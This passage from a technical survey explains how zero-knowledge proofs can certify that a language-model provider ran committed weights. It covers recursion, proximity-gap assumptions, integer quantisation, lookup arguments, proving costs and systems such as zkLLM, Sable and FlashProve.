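The assumptions also differ in how long they are likely to last. A large quantum computer would break both pairings and discrete logarithms, but no known quantum attack seriously weakens good hash functions. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that the National Security Agency warned the same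 day that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Certificates are less exposed to that danger than encrypted messages. A break would let people forge new certificates, but it wouldn't undo a check a customer had already made. Groth16's zero knowledge holds even against unlimited computing power, so old certificates would not reveal the weights either.

### Certifying the check itself

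A verifier is a program, so a prover can certify that the verifier accepted another certificate, a technique called recursion. The size of the outer certificate depends on how long the inner check runs, and that check takes much less computation than the model itself. If the outermost layer is Groth16, the final certificate is 192 bytes for a model of any size.

Recursion takes extra proving time, mostly because of hashing. The 100 openings in the Kilian example involve 4,000 hashes. The standard hash function SHA-256 needs roughly 25,000 equations per hash, or 100 million in total. Poseidon, a hash function designed for proof systems, needs about 300 per hash, or 1.2 million in total. But Poseidon is much slower than SHA-256 on ordinary hardware, and the prover has to hash the entire witness with it. Square-root certificates are harder to shrink because they contain more data to hash. The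 10 megabytes of columns in the Ligero example take about 150,000 SHA-256 steps, or nearly four billion equations.

Recursion also lets a provider divide the work by certifying each layer of a model on a different machine and merging the certificates in pairs until one remains. Each machine then needs memory for only one part of the witness.

Folding postpones most of this work. Nova, which introduced the technique in this form in 2021, starts with two claims that the same equations hold for different values. It multiplies one claim by a random number and adds it to the other. Squared terms produce a leftover, which the prover computes and commits to. The result is a single claim of the same form which, except with tiny probability, is true only if both originals were. The prover folds in one claim after another and makes a full certificate only for the final combined claim. This suits computations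 that repeat the same step many times, as a transformer does with its layers.

*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) applies recursion to neural networks. Its system reduces the claim about the whole network to claims about single matrix operations, then certifies that the reduction was correct. For *M* operations on *n* by *n* matrices, the prover's work grows with *Mn*², while certificate size and checking time grow with log(*Mn*). The *Mn*² figure must exclude the matrix multiplications, which take on the order of *n*³ steps. The system also hides the network's architecture, which other systems have to reveal to the verifier.

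Recursion weakens the theoretical guarantee. The security proof for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function as a random table, but the outer prover has to write the hash function as equations, which is impossible for a random table. Designers generally accept this gap because they know of no attack that uses it against a well-chosen hash function.

### Work that no certificate removes

In any design, the verifier has to read the prompt and the reply, because a prover could change any word the verifier skipped. This adds little work for a customer, who reads the reply anyway. An auditor with a million conversations could check certificates against fingerprints of the texts, but someone still has to read the texts to compute the fingerprints.

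Somebody has to read all *N* weights to commit to them. If the commitment did not depend on some weight, the provider could later change that weight without detection. KZG and discrete-logarithm commitments can reduce the work of updates, because the commitments to two polynomials add up to the commitment to their sum. After changing 1% of the weights, the provider only needs to commit to the change and add that to the old commitment. Retraining the whole model changes nearly every weight, so this method saves no work in that case.

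The provider has to run the model to get the reply, but the limit on the time needed to certify that reply is weaker. Running the prover and the verifier together settles whether a claim is true, so their combined time can't be less than that of the fastest way to settle it. Settling a claim can be much easier than computing the answer, as Freivalds' check and Thaler's protocol show for matrix products. This limit therefore doesn't rule out a proving overhead far below 1, and the much higher overheads of Sable and FlashProve are not a theoretical minimum.

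### Why very short certificates need assumptions

Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad showed in 1998 that if a short proof is safe even against cheats with unlimited computing power, a computer can decide the claim without a prover. A conversation of *b* bits between prover and checker can go in at most 2ᵇ ways, so the computer can work through all of them and calculate how often the best possible prover would succeed. If every claim in NP (those with a witness that is easy to check) had such a proof of about log *n* bits, all of these problems would have fast algorithms, which hardly any computer scientist believes. Very short certificates for NP therefore have to rely on limits to a cheat's computing power.

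The strength of this argument depends on how hard NP problems are, and one belief about that was refuted in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. If so, an unconditionally sound proof for 3-SAT would need a length proportional to *n*. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. This stricter bound therefore no longer has any support. The argument against proofs of log *n* or log² *n* bits survives, because proofs that short would require far faster algorithms. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular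 AI, 2026) adds that the refutation would not make P equal to NP.

When the weights are secret, committing to them with a short fingerprint already requires the assumption that nobody can find two weight files with the same fingerprint. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and its fingerprint 32 bytes, so an astronomical number of other files share that fingerprint. Whatever the reply, some of them would probably produce it. Proving only that suitable weights exist therefore gives a customer no assurance, because such weights nearly always exist. A useful certificate has to show that the provider has them, which is what "of knowledge" means in the full name of a SNARK, and this protects the customer only as long as the assumption holds.

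Cryptographers prefer falsifiable assumptions, where a referee could quickly confirm that somebody had broken them. The hardness of factoring is an example, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. In 2011, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved that the usual kind of security proof, which uses a successful cheat as a black box to break the assumption, cannot base short non-interactive arguments for all of NP on a falsifiable assumption. Practical systems therefore rely on idealised hash functions, or on assumptions that anyone who produces a certain curve point must know how it was made. The 2011 result concerns cheats who pick their false claim after seeing the public setup. Brent Waters and David Wu found a way around it in 2024 with program obfuscation and stronger hardness assumptions, but their construction is far too slow for practical use.

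Deterministic computations are easier, because the verifier could in principle redo them. Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin showed in 2021 that every polynomial-time computation of this kind has a short non-interactive argument under a standard, falsifiable assumption about lattices. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations that contain small random errors. Running a model with fixed random draws qualifies as such a computation only if the weights are open or the verifier can trust whoever computed the fingerprint. None of the systems in the table uses this construction, which is mainly of theoretical interest.

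Lattice assumptions also face a theoretical quantum attack, which unreleased Claude models found and Anthropic published in November 2026. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards, and the company sees no real-world risk.

### How many spot checks are enough?

The soundness of hash-based certificates depends on a property of Reed–Solomon codes called a proximity gap. A prover may commit to a list that isn't a valid codeword, meaning its entries don't all lie on one low-degree polynomial. If the list differs from every codeword in a share δ of its positions, one random spot check misses the problem with probability 1 − δ. To save work, verifiers combine many lists with random multipliers and check only the combination. A proximity gap guarantees that bad lists rarely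 combine into a good one.

A certificate needs fewer spot checks when the guarantee holds for a larger δ. The table shows this for a code that makes its data four times longer, ignoring small safety margins.

| Largest δ covered | Spot checks for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/8 (at most one codeword is this close) | 189 | proved |
| 1/2 (the Johnson radius) | 128 | proved up to any fixed margin below it |
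| 3/4 (capacity) | 64 | false very close to capacity; proved at a fixed margin below it for some fields |

Designers of many systems chose parameters as if the guarantee held up to capacity, which halves the number of spot checks compared with the Johnson radius. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), deployed systems aim for 128-bit security but fully reach it only if the conjectures hold.

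In *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (November 2025), Crites and Stewart disproved the versions of the conjectures that reach capacity, including those behind FRI and WHIR. In *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (2026), Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck gave a simple counterexample for a kind of code that many proof systems use. The failures occur about 1/log *n* below capacity, a margin that shrinks as the code gets longer. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) found strong attacks on codes that combine a small field with a larger one, in parameter ranges that practical systems use. These attacks start from the number of codewords near a given list. Each nearby codeword is another polynomial that a cheating prover could later pretend to have committed to.

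According to *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation offered a million dollars in prizes for settling these questions. In August 2026, the foundation opened a public contest for AI agents. One entry contained a proof, for one code, of a bound on the number of nearby codewords out to a radius of 0.2929306, slightly beyond the Johnson radius of 0.2928932. This result inspired Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues to write *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (2026). With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, they showed that codes over prime fields have a manageable number of nearby codewords at any fixed margin below capacity. Jeronimo extended the method to proximity gaps in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2026).

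These proofs don't contradict the counterexamples, because Jeronimo's margin stays fixed as the code grows, but they don't yet justify using 64 spot checks. Jeronimo bounds the chance of a bad combination by *n*ᶜ/*q*, where *q* is the field size and the exponent *C* depends on the margin. With *n* = 2²⁰ and *q* = 2¹²⁴, the bound is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ only if *C* is below 1.2, and Jeronimo doesn't claim that the constants are practical. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) also shows that at some fixed margins below capacity, the number of nearby codewords grows with the length of the code, even over prime fields.

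The type of field also matters. The version in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) covers fields built from a prime larger than the number of values in the message. A 31-bit prime meets this condition for messages of up to about two billion values. Fields built from bits don't meet it, and other researchers have shown that some codes over these fields can't have a comparable guarantee all the way to capacity.

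A cautious designer can use the Johnson radius and accept about twice as many spot checks. This changes the certificate's size by a constant factor but not the growth rates in the table of families. Even at smaller radii, the proved error grows with the length of the code. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, estimate that this loses 20 to 30 bits of security in many practical cases, which systems make up for with larger fields or extra computation. They propose replacing the random multiplier α with α + β*x*, which varies along the list. For codes of length 2²⁰ over a 128-bit field, this lowers the error bound from 2⁻¹⁰⁸ to about 2⁻¹²², so a prover could reach the same security with a smaller field.

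## How is a language model turned into something provable, and where does the effort go?

Sum-checks and polynomial commitments handle additions and multiplications in a finite field. A language model also rounds, compares numbers, and takes square roots and exponentials, normally in floating point. To certify a model, a provider first has to express all these steps as equations over the field. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this once for each kind of operation and then combines the pieces into proofs for models of different designs.

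### From decimals to whole numbers

*JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest conversion, which multiplies every number by a fixed scale and drops the fraction. With a scale of 16, 1.3 becomes 20 and 2.6 becomes 41. Their product, 820, includes the scale twice, so the model divides it by 16 and drops the fraction again, leaving 51. This represents 51/16, or about 3.19, while the true product is 3.38.

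Sable loses less accuracy because it uses many scales. It stores weights as whole numbers from −127 to 127, with a separate scale for each column of a weight matrix, and rounds each row of activations to the same range before a matrix product. The product of the two whole-number matrices is then exact, and Thaler's sum-check protocol can certify it. Each entry is a sum of at most 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers, so it stays below 2²⁹ and fits into a field with a 31-bit prime. The model then has to scale the result back down, which requires rounding.

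### Rounding

No simple polynomial rounds a number, so the prover supplies the rounded result and proves that it is correct. Suppose the model divides 37 by 8 and rounds to the nearest whole number *c*. The prover supplies *c* = 5 and shows that 37 + 4 − 8*c*, which equals 1, lies between 0 and 7. No other whole number *c* gives a value in that range.

A wrong answer can also meet this condition in a finite field. With *p* = 101, the false result *c* = 17 gives 41 − 136 = −95, which equals 6 in the field. The prover therefore also has to show that *c* is small enough for 8*c* to be below *p*. Solberg adds such bounds to every equation in Sable, because a dishonest prover could exploit any equation that holds in the field but not for ordinary whole numbers.

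Gold and colleagues show that a number lies in a range by writing it in binary and proving that each digit *d* satisfies *d*(*d* − 1) = 0. A 24-bit number adds 24 values to the witness. Sable instead does a single lookup in a list of all permitted values, however wide the range is.

In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues also use range checks to prove divisions and square roots. To prove that *y* is the rounded square root of *x*, the prover shows that (2*y* − 1)² ≤ 4*x* < (2*y* + 1)². For *x* = 50 and *y* = 7, this is 169 ≤ 200 < 225. Range checks were the bottleneck in their system, so they merged neighbouring roundings into one wherever they could. By their formulas, merging removes 29% of the roundings in GPT-2's attention for a 32-token text and about 64% for 1,024 tokens.

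### Looking up one activation value

Many models apply a curve called SiLU, *x*/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to individual numbers. The prover and verifier can agree on a table of its values in advance. Here is a tiny one, with outputs in tenths:

| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −2 | −3 | 0 | 7 | 18 |
| Input + 11 × output, in the field with *p* = 101 | 77 | 67 | 0 | 78 | 99 |

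Suppose a layer applies SiLU to 1, −1 and 1. The prover commits to the outputs 7, −3 and 7, and to how often it used each column of the table (once for input −1 and twice for input 1). The verifier picks two random numbers only after the prover has committed. The first, here 11, is used to merge each input and its output into the single value in the bottom row. The second, *Z*, is used to compare two sums. One sum adds 1/(*Z* − *a*) for every merged value *a* that the prover used, and the other adds count/(*Z* − *v*) for every table value *v*.

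Take *Z* = 80. In this field 1/(80 − 78) = 1/2 = 51, because 2 × 51 leaves a remainder of 1, and 1/(80 − 67) = 1/13 = 70. Both sums come to 51 + 70 + 51 = 172, which is 71 in this field. If the prover had claimed an output of 8 for the last activation, its merged value would be 89, which isn't in the table, and the first sum would be 76 instead of 71. Whatever counts the prover committed to, the two sums would then agree for at most five values of *Z*. In practice both random numbers come from a much larger field, and a chain of sum-checks spares the verifier from adding up the fractions itself.

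Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, applied this kind of lookup argument to large language models. They also avoided huge tables for exponentials. Since e^(*a*+*b*) = e^*a* · e^*b*, the prover can split a 24-bit input into three 8-bit digits, look each one up in a table of 256 entries and multiply the results. Sable instead uses a single table of 67 million rows for all its fixed functions and ranges.

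The method can miss errors in small fields. If a cheating prover uses the same false entry exactly *p* times, where *p* is the field's prime, that entry's fractions add up to zero and the error goes undetected. A 31-bit prime is only about two billion, while Solberg counts 700 billion lookups for a 16,384-token text, so Sable splits the lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰.

### One layer from start to finish

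These techniques cover all the steps of a transformer layer in Sable:

1. **Normalisation.** The model rescales each token's row of numbers to a standard size. A sum-check proves the sum of their squares, and a table supplies one divided by the square root.
2. **Queries, keys and values.** Matrix products turn each row into a query, a key and a value. Sum-checks certify the products and range checks certify the rounding.
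3. **Softmax.** The model compares each query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights. The prover states the highest score in each row, subtracts every score from it and looks up the exponentials of the differences. The table has no negative inputs, so if the stated maximum is too low, at least one lookup fails. The prover also shows that the maximum is one of the scores in the row.
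4. **Mixing.** A sum-check certifies the weighted sum of the values, and a table of reciprocals handles the division by the total weight. Another matrix product follows, and the model adds the result to the token's row.
5. **Feed-forward block.** The model normalises the row again, computes two matrix products, applies SiLU to one of them and multiplies the two together. It puts the result through a third matrix product and adds that to the row.

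For a mixture-of-experts model, the proof must also show that the model used the right experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small matrix product scores 128 experts for each token, and the model runs the eight with the highest scores. Without this check, a provider could pick other experts. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) builds a mixture-of-experts layer from general-purpose parts, including one that selects the highest scores.

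After its last layer, Qwen2.5-32B outputs a score for each of the 152,064 entries in its vocabulary. If the policy is to pick the highest-scoring token, the prover subtracts every other score from the highest and uses range checks to show that no difference is negative. Ties go to the entry that comes first in the vocabulary.

The whole procedure needs about 43 million lookups per token for the 16,384-token text, or about one lookup for every 1,700 arithmetic operations in the model.

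### Why proving costs so much more than running

The first of four reasons Xia and colleagues give is the size of the numbers. AI chips are built to multiply 8- and 16-bit numbers, while provers work with field elements of 31 to 64 bits, or about 256 bits for elliptic-curve systems. On a GPU that handles 32 bits at a time, multiplying two 256-bit numbers by the simplest method takes 64 smaller multiplications. Until recently, provers also left the GPU's tensor cores idle.

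The second reason is the witness. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, about 200 times the size of the model's 16-bit weights. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

Third, the prover has to commit to all this data. In one hash-based scheme, committing to 268 million values and proving an evaluation took 463 seconds on a server processor, and Sable's witness for 16,384 tokens is more than 2,000 times as large. Fourth, if the witness doesn't fit in GPU memory, the prover has to move data back and forth between the GPU and the rest of the machine.

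Xia and colleagues compared provers with ordinary 16-bit runs on the same machine. For one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as the plain computation. VeriLoRA took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long for a fine-tuning step. Sable's much lower overhead of 41 to 50 times is relative to its own integer engine, so the figures aren't quite comparable.

### Where the time goes

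Xia and colleagues ran six provers and recorded where the proving time went in each. The proof systems, tasks and hardware differ too much to rank the provers by speed, so the table gives shares of proving time.

| Prover | Task | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer, 7 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens: opening 36%, witness 32%. 2,048 tokens: opening 26%, witness 44% |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning step, 7 billion parameters | Opening 47% at 64 tokens and 26% at 2,048; lookups 27–39% |
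| DeepProve | Whole model, 270 million parameters | Commitment 18–25%, opening 5–9%; 45–63% is a mix of lookups and sum-checks |
| Expander | One transformer block | Sum-checks 80–85%, commitment and opening 2–6% |
| ZKTorch | One feed-forward block | Commitment 56% |
| VeriDP | Privacy-preserving training of small networks | Commitment and opening near zero |

No single step always takes the most work, and in zkLLM a different step takes the most when the text doubles in length. The evidence for large models comes almost entirely from sum-check provers with elliptic-curve commitments. Xia and colleagues found no hash-based prover that could run a large language model from end to end, but they don't include Sable or FlashProve.

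In the VeriLoRA measurements, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, and about 12.4 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Over the same range, the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds for the smaller model. Total proving time rose from 38 to 253 seconds for 32 times as many tokens, so the time per token fell from about 0.6 to 0.12 seconds. Very short texts are therefore inefficient to prove, unless the provider can spread the time spent opening the weights over several requests.

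In Xia and colleagues' measurements, moving data took at most 8% of proving time, so memory capacity was the tighter limit. The 13-billion-parameter fine-tuning step peaked at 56 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens. It was too big for the 40-gigabyte GPU and took 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte one. The 7-billion-parameter step peaked at 39.9 gigabytes. Memory can also be a limit for small models. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory for 1,024 tokens through a 270-million-parameter model.

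Lookup tables can also take up a lot of memory. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that proving one feed-forward block took 10.4 gigabytes at a width of 256 and 18.1 gigabytes at a width of 512, where the system switched to a larger table. Doubling the width again while keeping the larger table raised memory use only to 22.5 gigabytes.

### What faster hardware can do

Software optimizations don't always make proving faster. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have sped it up, but proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Keeping the program running between steps and avoiding disk transfers saved 3.6 seconds, but a different method for adding curve points and a new way of generating the witness added 3.5. The code they tested also had a security flaw, since it still accepted a proof after they altered the weights.

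They then timed the seven basic operations that take up most of a prover's time: adding curve points, number-theoretic transforms (the finite-field version of the Fourier transform), sum-checks, lookups, hashing, encoding with error-correcting codes, and field multiplication. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, encoding used about three quarters of the available memory bandwidth, so faster memory would speed it up. Simple sum-checks used all of the GPU's capacity for integer instructions but only 31–59% of the bandwidth, so more integer units would speed them up. Lookups spent much of their time waiting for parallel threads to synchronize, which neither change would fix.

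A chip that speeds up only one operation speeds up the whole proof by less, because the other operations take as long as before. A GPU design called Chimera made sum-checks eight times faster but whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because the commitment became the bottleneck. For zkLLM at 2,048 tokens, even if openings took no time, the proof would be only 1.34 times faster.

Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware designs, with reported speed-ups ranging from a few times to more than a thousand times. Nine mainly accelerate curve operations or number-theoretic transforms, while provers for large models depend heavily on sum-checks and lookups. None of the 20 is built around lookups, and only one speeds up witness generation. Three were tested on neural networks, all convolutional, a type used mostly for images.

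A custom chip could also be obsolete before it ships, because proof systems have moved from 256-bit to 31-bit fields within a few years. Xia and colleagues therefore favour programmable designs and AI chips that providers already own. Researchers have used tensor cores and Google's TPUs for field arithmetic. If the served model were an integer model, its ordinary run on those chips could also produce most of the witness.

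### The integer model and the served model

A provider could avoid the conversion to integers by proving the floating-point computation directly, but this takes far too much time and memory today. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving one token in one block of Qwen2.5-14B would take 33.87 hours in floating point, compared with a measured 95 seconds in integers. The floating-point proof would also need 73 to 139 times as much memory. Each floating-point operation requires extra equations to align exponents, normalise the result and round it.

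The integer model is close to the original but not identical. Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit model on Wikipedia text, and their most likely tokens matched at 86.3% of positions. If disagreements were independent, only about 5% of 20-token replies would match completely. Many disagreements are between two acceptable words, so the integer model is not necessarily much worse. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

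The mismatch means an honest provider can fail to produce a certificate. If it serves the floating-point model and tries to certify the reply afterwards, the proof fails at the first token where the integer model would have produced a different one. Even if the provider serves the integer model, an unusual input may push a value outside the range of a table, and Sable's prover must then abort. With open weights, a customer can rerun the integer model and confirm the problem, but with secret weights the customer cannot tell an honest failure from a refusal.

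*FlashProve-Next* points out that these failures also leak information. Whether a certificate can be made depends on hidden activations, so a customer who sees which requests fail learns something about those activations. Over enough requests, any failure rate above zero breaks strict zero knowledge.

The most direct remedy is to serve the integer model and make it more accurate. Solberg found that choosing better scales for queries and keys removed 53% of the loss in prediction quality for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B, without adding to the computation needed for the proof. Some vocabulary entries produce extreme values as the first token of a prompt, which can cause aborts, so Solberg also runs every entry in that position and widens the ranges where necessary. The provider still has to replace its serving software, and customers have to accept a slightly different model.

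Another approach is to certify that the floating-point result is close enough to the exact one. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) gives an interactive proof in which an honest prover always succeeds if its result is within a stated distance of the exact result. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, so a single tolerance for a whole language model would have to be loose. *FlashProve-Next* instead records the inputs and outputs of each operation during the ordinary run and checks operations separately, so each tolerance covers the rounding error of one operation. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of the 1.85 million blocks of matrix products or 1.96 million rows from other operations.

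Tolerances leave some room for cheating, since a provider can skip any work that changes the result by less than the permitted rounding error. In attention, it can skip tokens with very small weights. *FlashProve-Next* tested this on Qwen3-4B with a hypothetical provider that knows exactly which tokens it can ignore. If the system checks only the attention outputs, the provider saves 12–15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000. Checking the total softmax weight as well reduces the savings to 6–8% and 19–37%.

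## How do certificate size, checking time and proving time grow with model size?

If a model grows from one million to 400 billion parameters and nothing else changes, in theory a certificate of size log *n* should about double, one of size log² *n* should become nearly four times as large, and one of size √*n* should become about 630 times as large. Proving time should grow in proportion to the amount of arithmetic, up to 400,000-fold. Researchers have built provers for models across most of this range since 2017, but they have rarely tested the same prover on both small and large models, which makes these predictions hard to check.

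### From digit recognition to 400 billion parameters

SafetyNets, one of the first of these systems, was published in 2017 and ran sum-check proofs on networks of three or four layers that recognised handwritten digits or speech sounds. These networks squared numbers where a language model would apply a function such as SiLU, so they used only additions and multiplications and needed no lookups.

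In January 2023 the start-up Modulus Labs compared how proving time and memory grew in six proof systems, including Groth16, as multilayer perceptrons became wider and deeper. These networks are sequences of matrix products, each followed by an activation function. A year later zkLLM handled a model with 13 billion parameters.

The table gives published figures for zkLLM and later systems, along with the earlier figures for Sable.

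| System | Model | Text | Hardware | Proving time | Certificate | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | A100 GPU | 803 s | under 200 KB | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | one new token | 32-thread processor | under 25 s | – | – |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | one token | one processor core | 150 s | – | – |
| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek | – | – | – | constant size | – |
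| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | each token | – | 0.34 s | – | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | each token | – | 0.70 s | – | 1–3.7 s |
| NanoZK | one layer of width 128 | – | one processor | 94 s | 5.7 KB | 1.7 s for attention |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | one GPU | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | up to 16,000 tokens | H100 GPU | – | – | – |
| VerInf | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 1,000 tokens | DGX Spark | 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
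| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 1,024 tokens | H100 GPU | 58 s alone, 9.3 s in a batch of 24 | 18.78 MB | 17–21 s |

The systems don't all certify the same thing. The design of zkLLM covers a whole pass through the model, from the output back to the prompt. But Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe it as a proof of specific components, such as softmax. If they are right, the 803 seconds are the total time for proving the parts separately, not the time needed to make one finished certificate. Gailly and colleagues built a competing system, so they have an interest in describing zkLLM's proof as partial.

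They also call zkGPT a partial implementation because it certifies only a single token. Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT proves GPT-2 nearly 185 times faster than ZKML, an earlier system that needed about an hour on a processor.

DeepProve covers every token of a reply by taking the finished text as given and certifying that each token is the right one. A proof that followed the generation step by step would need either a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally demanding model of the computer's memory. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Spreading the work over several machines raises its throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute and lowers the memory each machine needs.

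NanoZK makes a separate proof for each part of each layer and links the proofs with a chain of hashes. The largest widths it measures are 128 for a full layer and 256 for attention alone, compared with 768 in GPT-2. For GPT-2, *NanoZK* projects a proving time of 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all twelve layers in sequence.

ZK-DeepSeek is a version of the DeepSeek model that uses only operations a proof system can handle. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, recursion keeps the model's certificate at a constant size without a secret setup.

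Attestable, an Israeli AI security company, presented its prover in August 2026 and has published results for Gemma 4 31B, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which also cites the zkPyTorch figure in the table, describes these as early results for an integer model on a single H100. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, meaning a soundness error of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that outsiders can't check this claim because Attestable doesn't name its proof system.

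### FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic published FlashProve on November 2, 2026, and lists co-authors from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, including Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Guy Weissenberg, who also work on proximity gaps. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, or about 16 billion without the embedding table. The certificate hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the model's architecture.

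The work has an offline and an online phase. In the offline phase, the provider spends about 39 minutes encoding the weights and committing to them. The provider keeps about 2.15 GB of data from this phase, and each customer downloads 6.24 MB once.

One commitment covers about 16 million requests. The limit probably comes from the zero-knowledge requirement. If each certificate opens some positions of the encoded weights, as in Sable, the provider has to mix in random values so that the openings reveal nothing. A fixed supply of random values can hide only a fixed number of openings. One GPU would need nearly five years to certify 16 million requests, so the 39 minutes add almost nothing to the time per request.

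In the online phase, the prover takes the prompt and the reply, recomputes the pass and records every matrix product, rounding and nonlinear function. It then proves that these steps used the committed weights and produced the stated output. The team used public 4-bit weights, converted them to an integer model and aimed for 128 bits of security.

In the main test, each certificate checked only the first output token after the prompt and confirmed that it had the highest score. In a second test, the certificates checked every token of the reply, and proving time did not measurably change, as expected, since the pass has to process all 1,024 tokens in either case. The rate of 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens. In the second test, FlashProve proved about 39 reply tokens per second.

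### Active parameters, batches and streaming

In each mixture-of-experts layer of Maverick, every token goes through one shared expert and one of 128 other experts, picked by a small router. The 127 experts not picked produce no intermediate values for that token, so the prover has nothing to commit to, look up or sum-check for them. It only has to show that the router picked the right expert. The prover's work per token therefore grows with the active parameters.

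The prover still needs nearly all the weights. With 1,024 tokens and 128 experts, each expert gets eight tokens on average, so almost every expert processes at least one. The weights take up about 232 GB, nearly three times the memory of an 80 GB GPU. FlashProve keeps them in ordinary memory and loads them onto the GPU in segments, so one H100 is enough if the machine also has about 290 GB of that memory.

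Batching spreads the work on the weights over several requests. A single request takes about 58 seconds to prove and a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, so batching raises throughput from 17.6 to 110 tokens per second. The GPU processes parts of the requests in parallel, and the whole batch shares the queries that check the weights against the commitment.

These two times fit a formula of about 51 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. For a batch of 64, the formula gives 510 seconds. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 123 tokens per second at that size, or 531 seconds, which is fairly close to the formula's result. The developers consider batches of 64 unreliable on 80 GB cards.

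The 51 seconds are probably spent mostly on loading the weights and proving that they match the commitment, although some of that time may come from GPU capacity that a single request leaves idle. The time for this work should grow with the total number of parameters, which is 400 billion, and the 7 seconds should grow with the 17 billion active ones. A dense model of the same total size, which uses all of its weights for every token, would need about 24 times as much work per request. By this estimate, FlashProve would certify about 6 tokens per second for a dense model with 400 billion parameters. Adding experts to Maverick without using more of them per token would lengthen only the fixed part and the 39-minute commitment.

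### What the overhead measures

To measure the overhead, the team ran Maverick in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used serving program. For the same 24 requests, the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as the prefill. At the highest load they tested, the ratio was about 94, probably because vLLM uses its GPUs more efficiently under heavy load.

Generating a reply token by token takes more GPU time than a prefill of the same length, so the overhead would be lower relative to the total GPU time for a reply. Sable's 41 to 50 is measured against its own integer engine, so it isn't directly comparable with 72 to 94.

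With FlashProve, the provider replies immediately, and separate hardware later recomputes the pass from a record of the conversation to make the certificate. Customers don't have to wait for a proof, but they may act on a tampered reply before the check fails. A failed check also can't recover data that an attacker has already smuggled out in replies.

The prototype accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, while frontier models accept hundreds of thousands or more. It also certifies only an integer model that always picks the highest-scoring token, so a genuine reply can fail the check if it came from a floating-point model or if its tokens were sampled at random. In one example from Anthropic, the floating-point model gave a boiling time of seven minutes and the integer model gave eight.

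### What the Lean proofs cover

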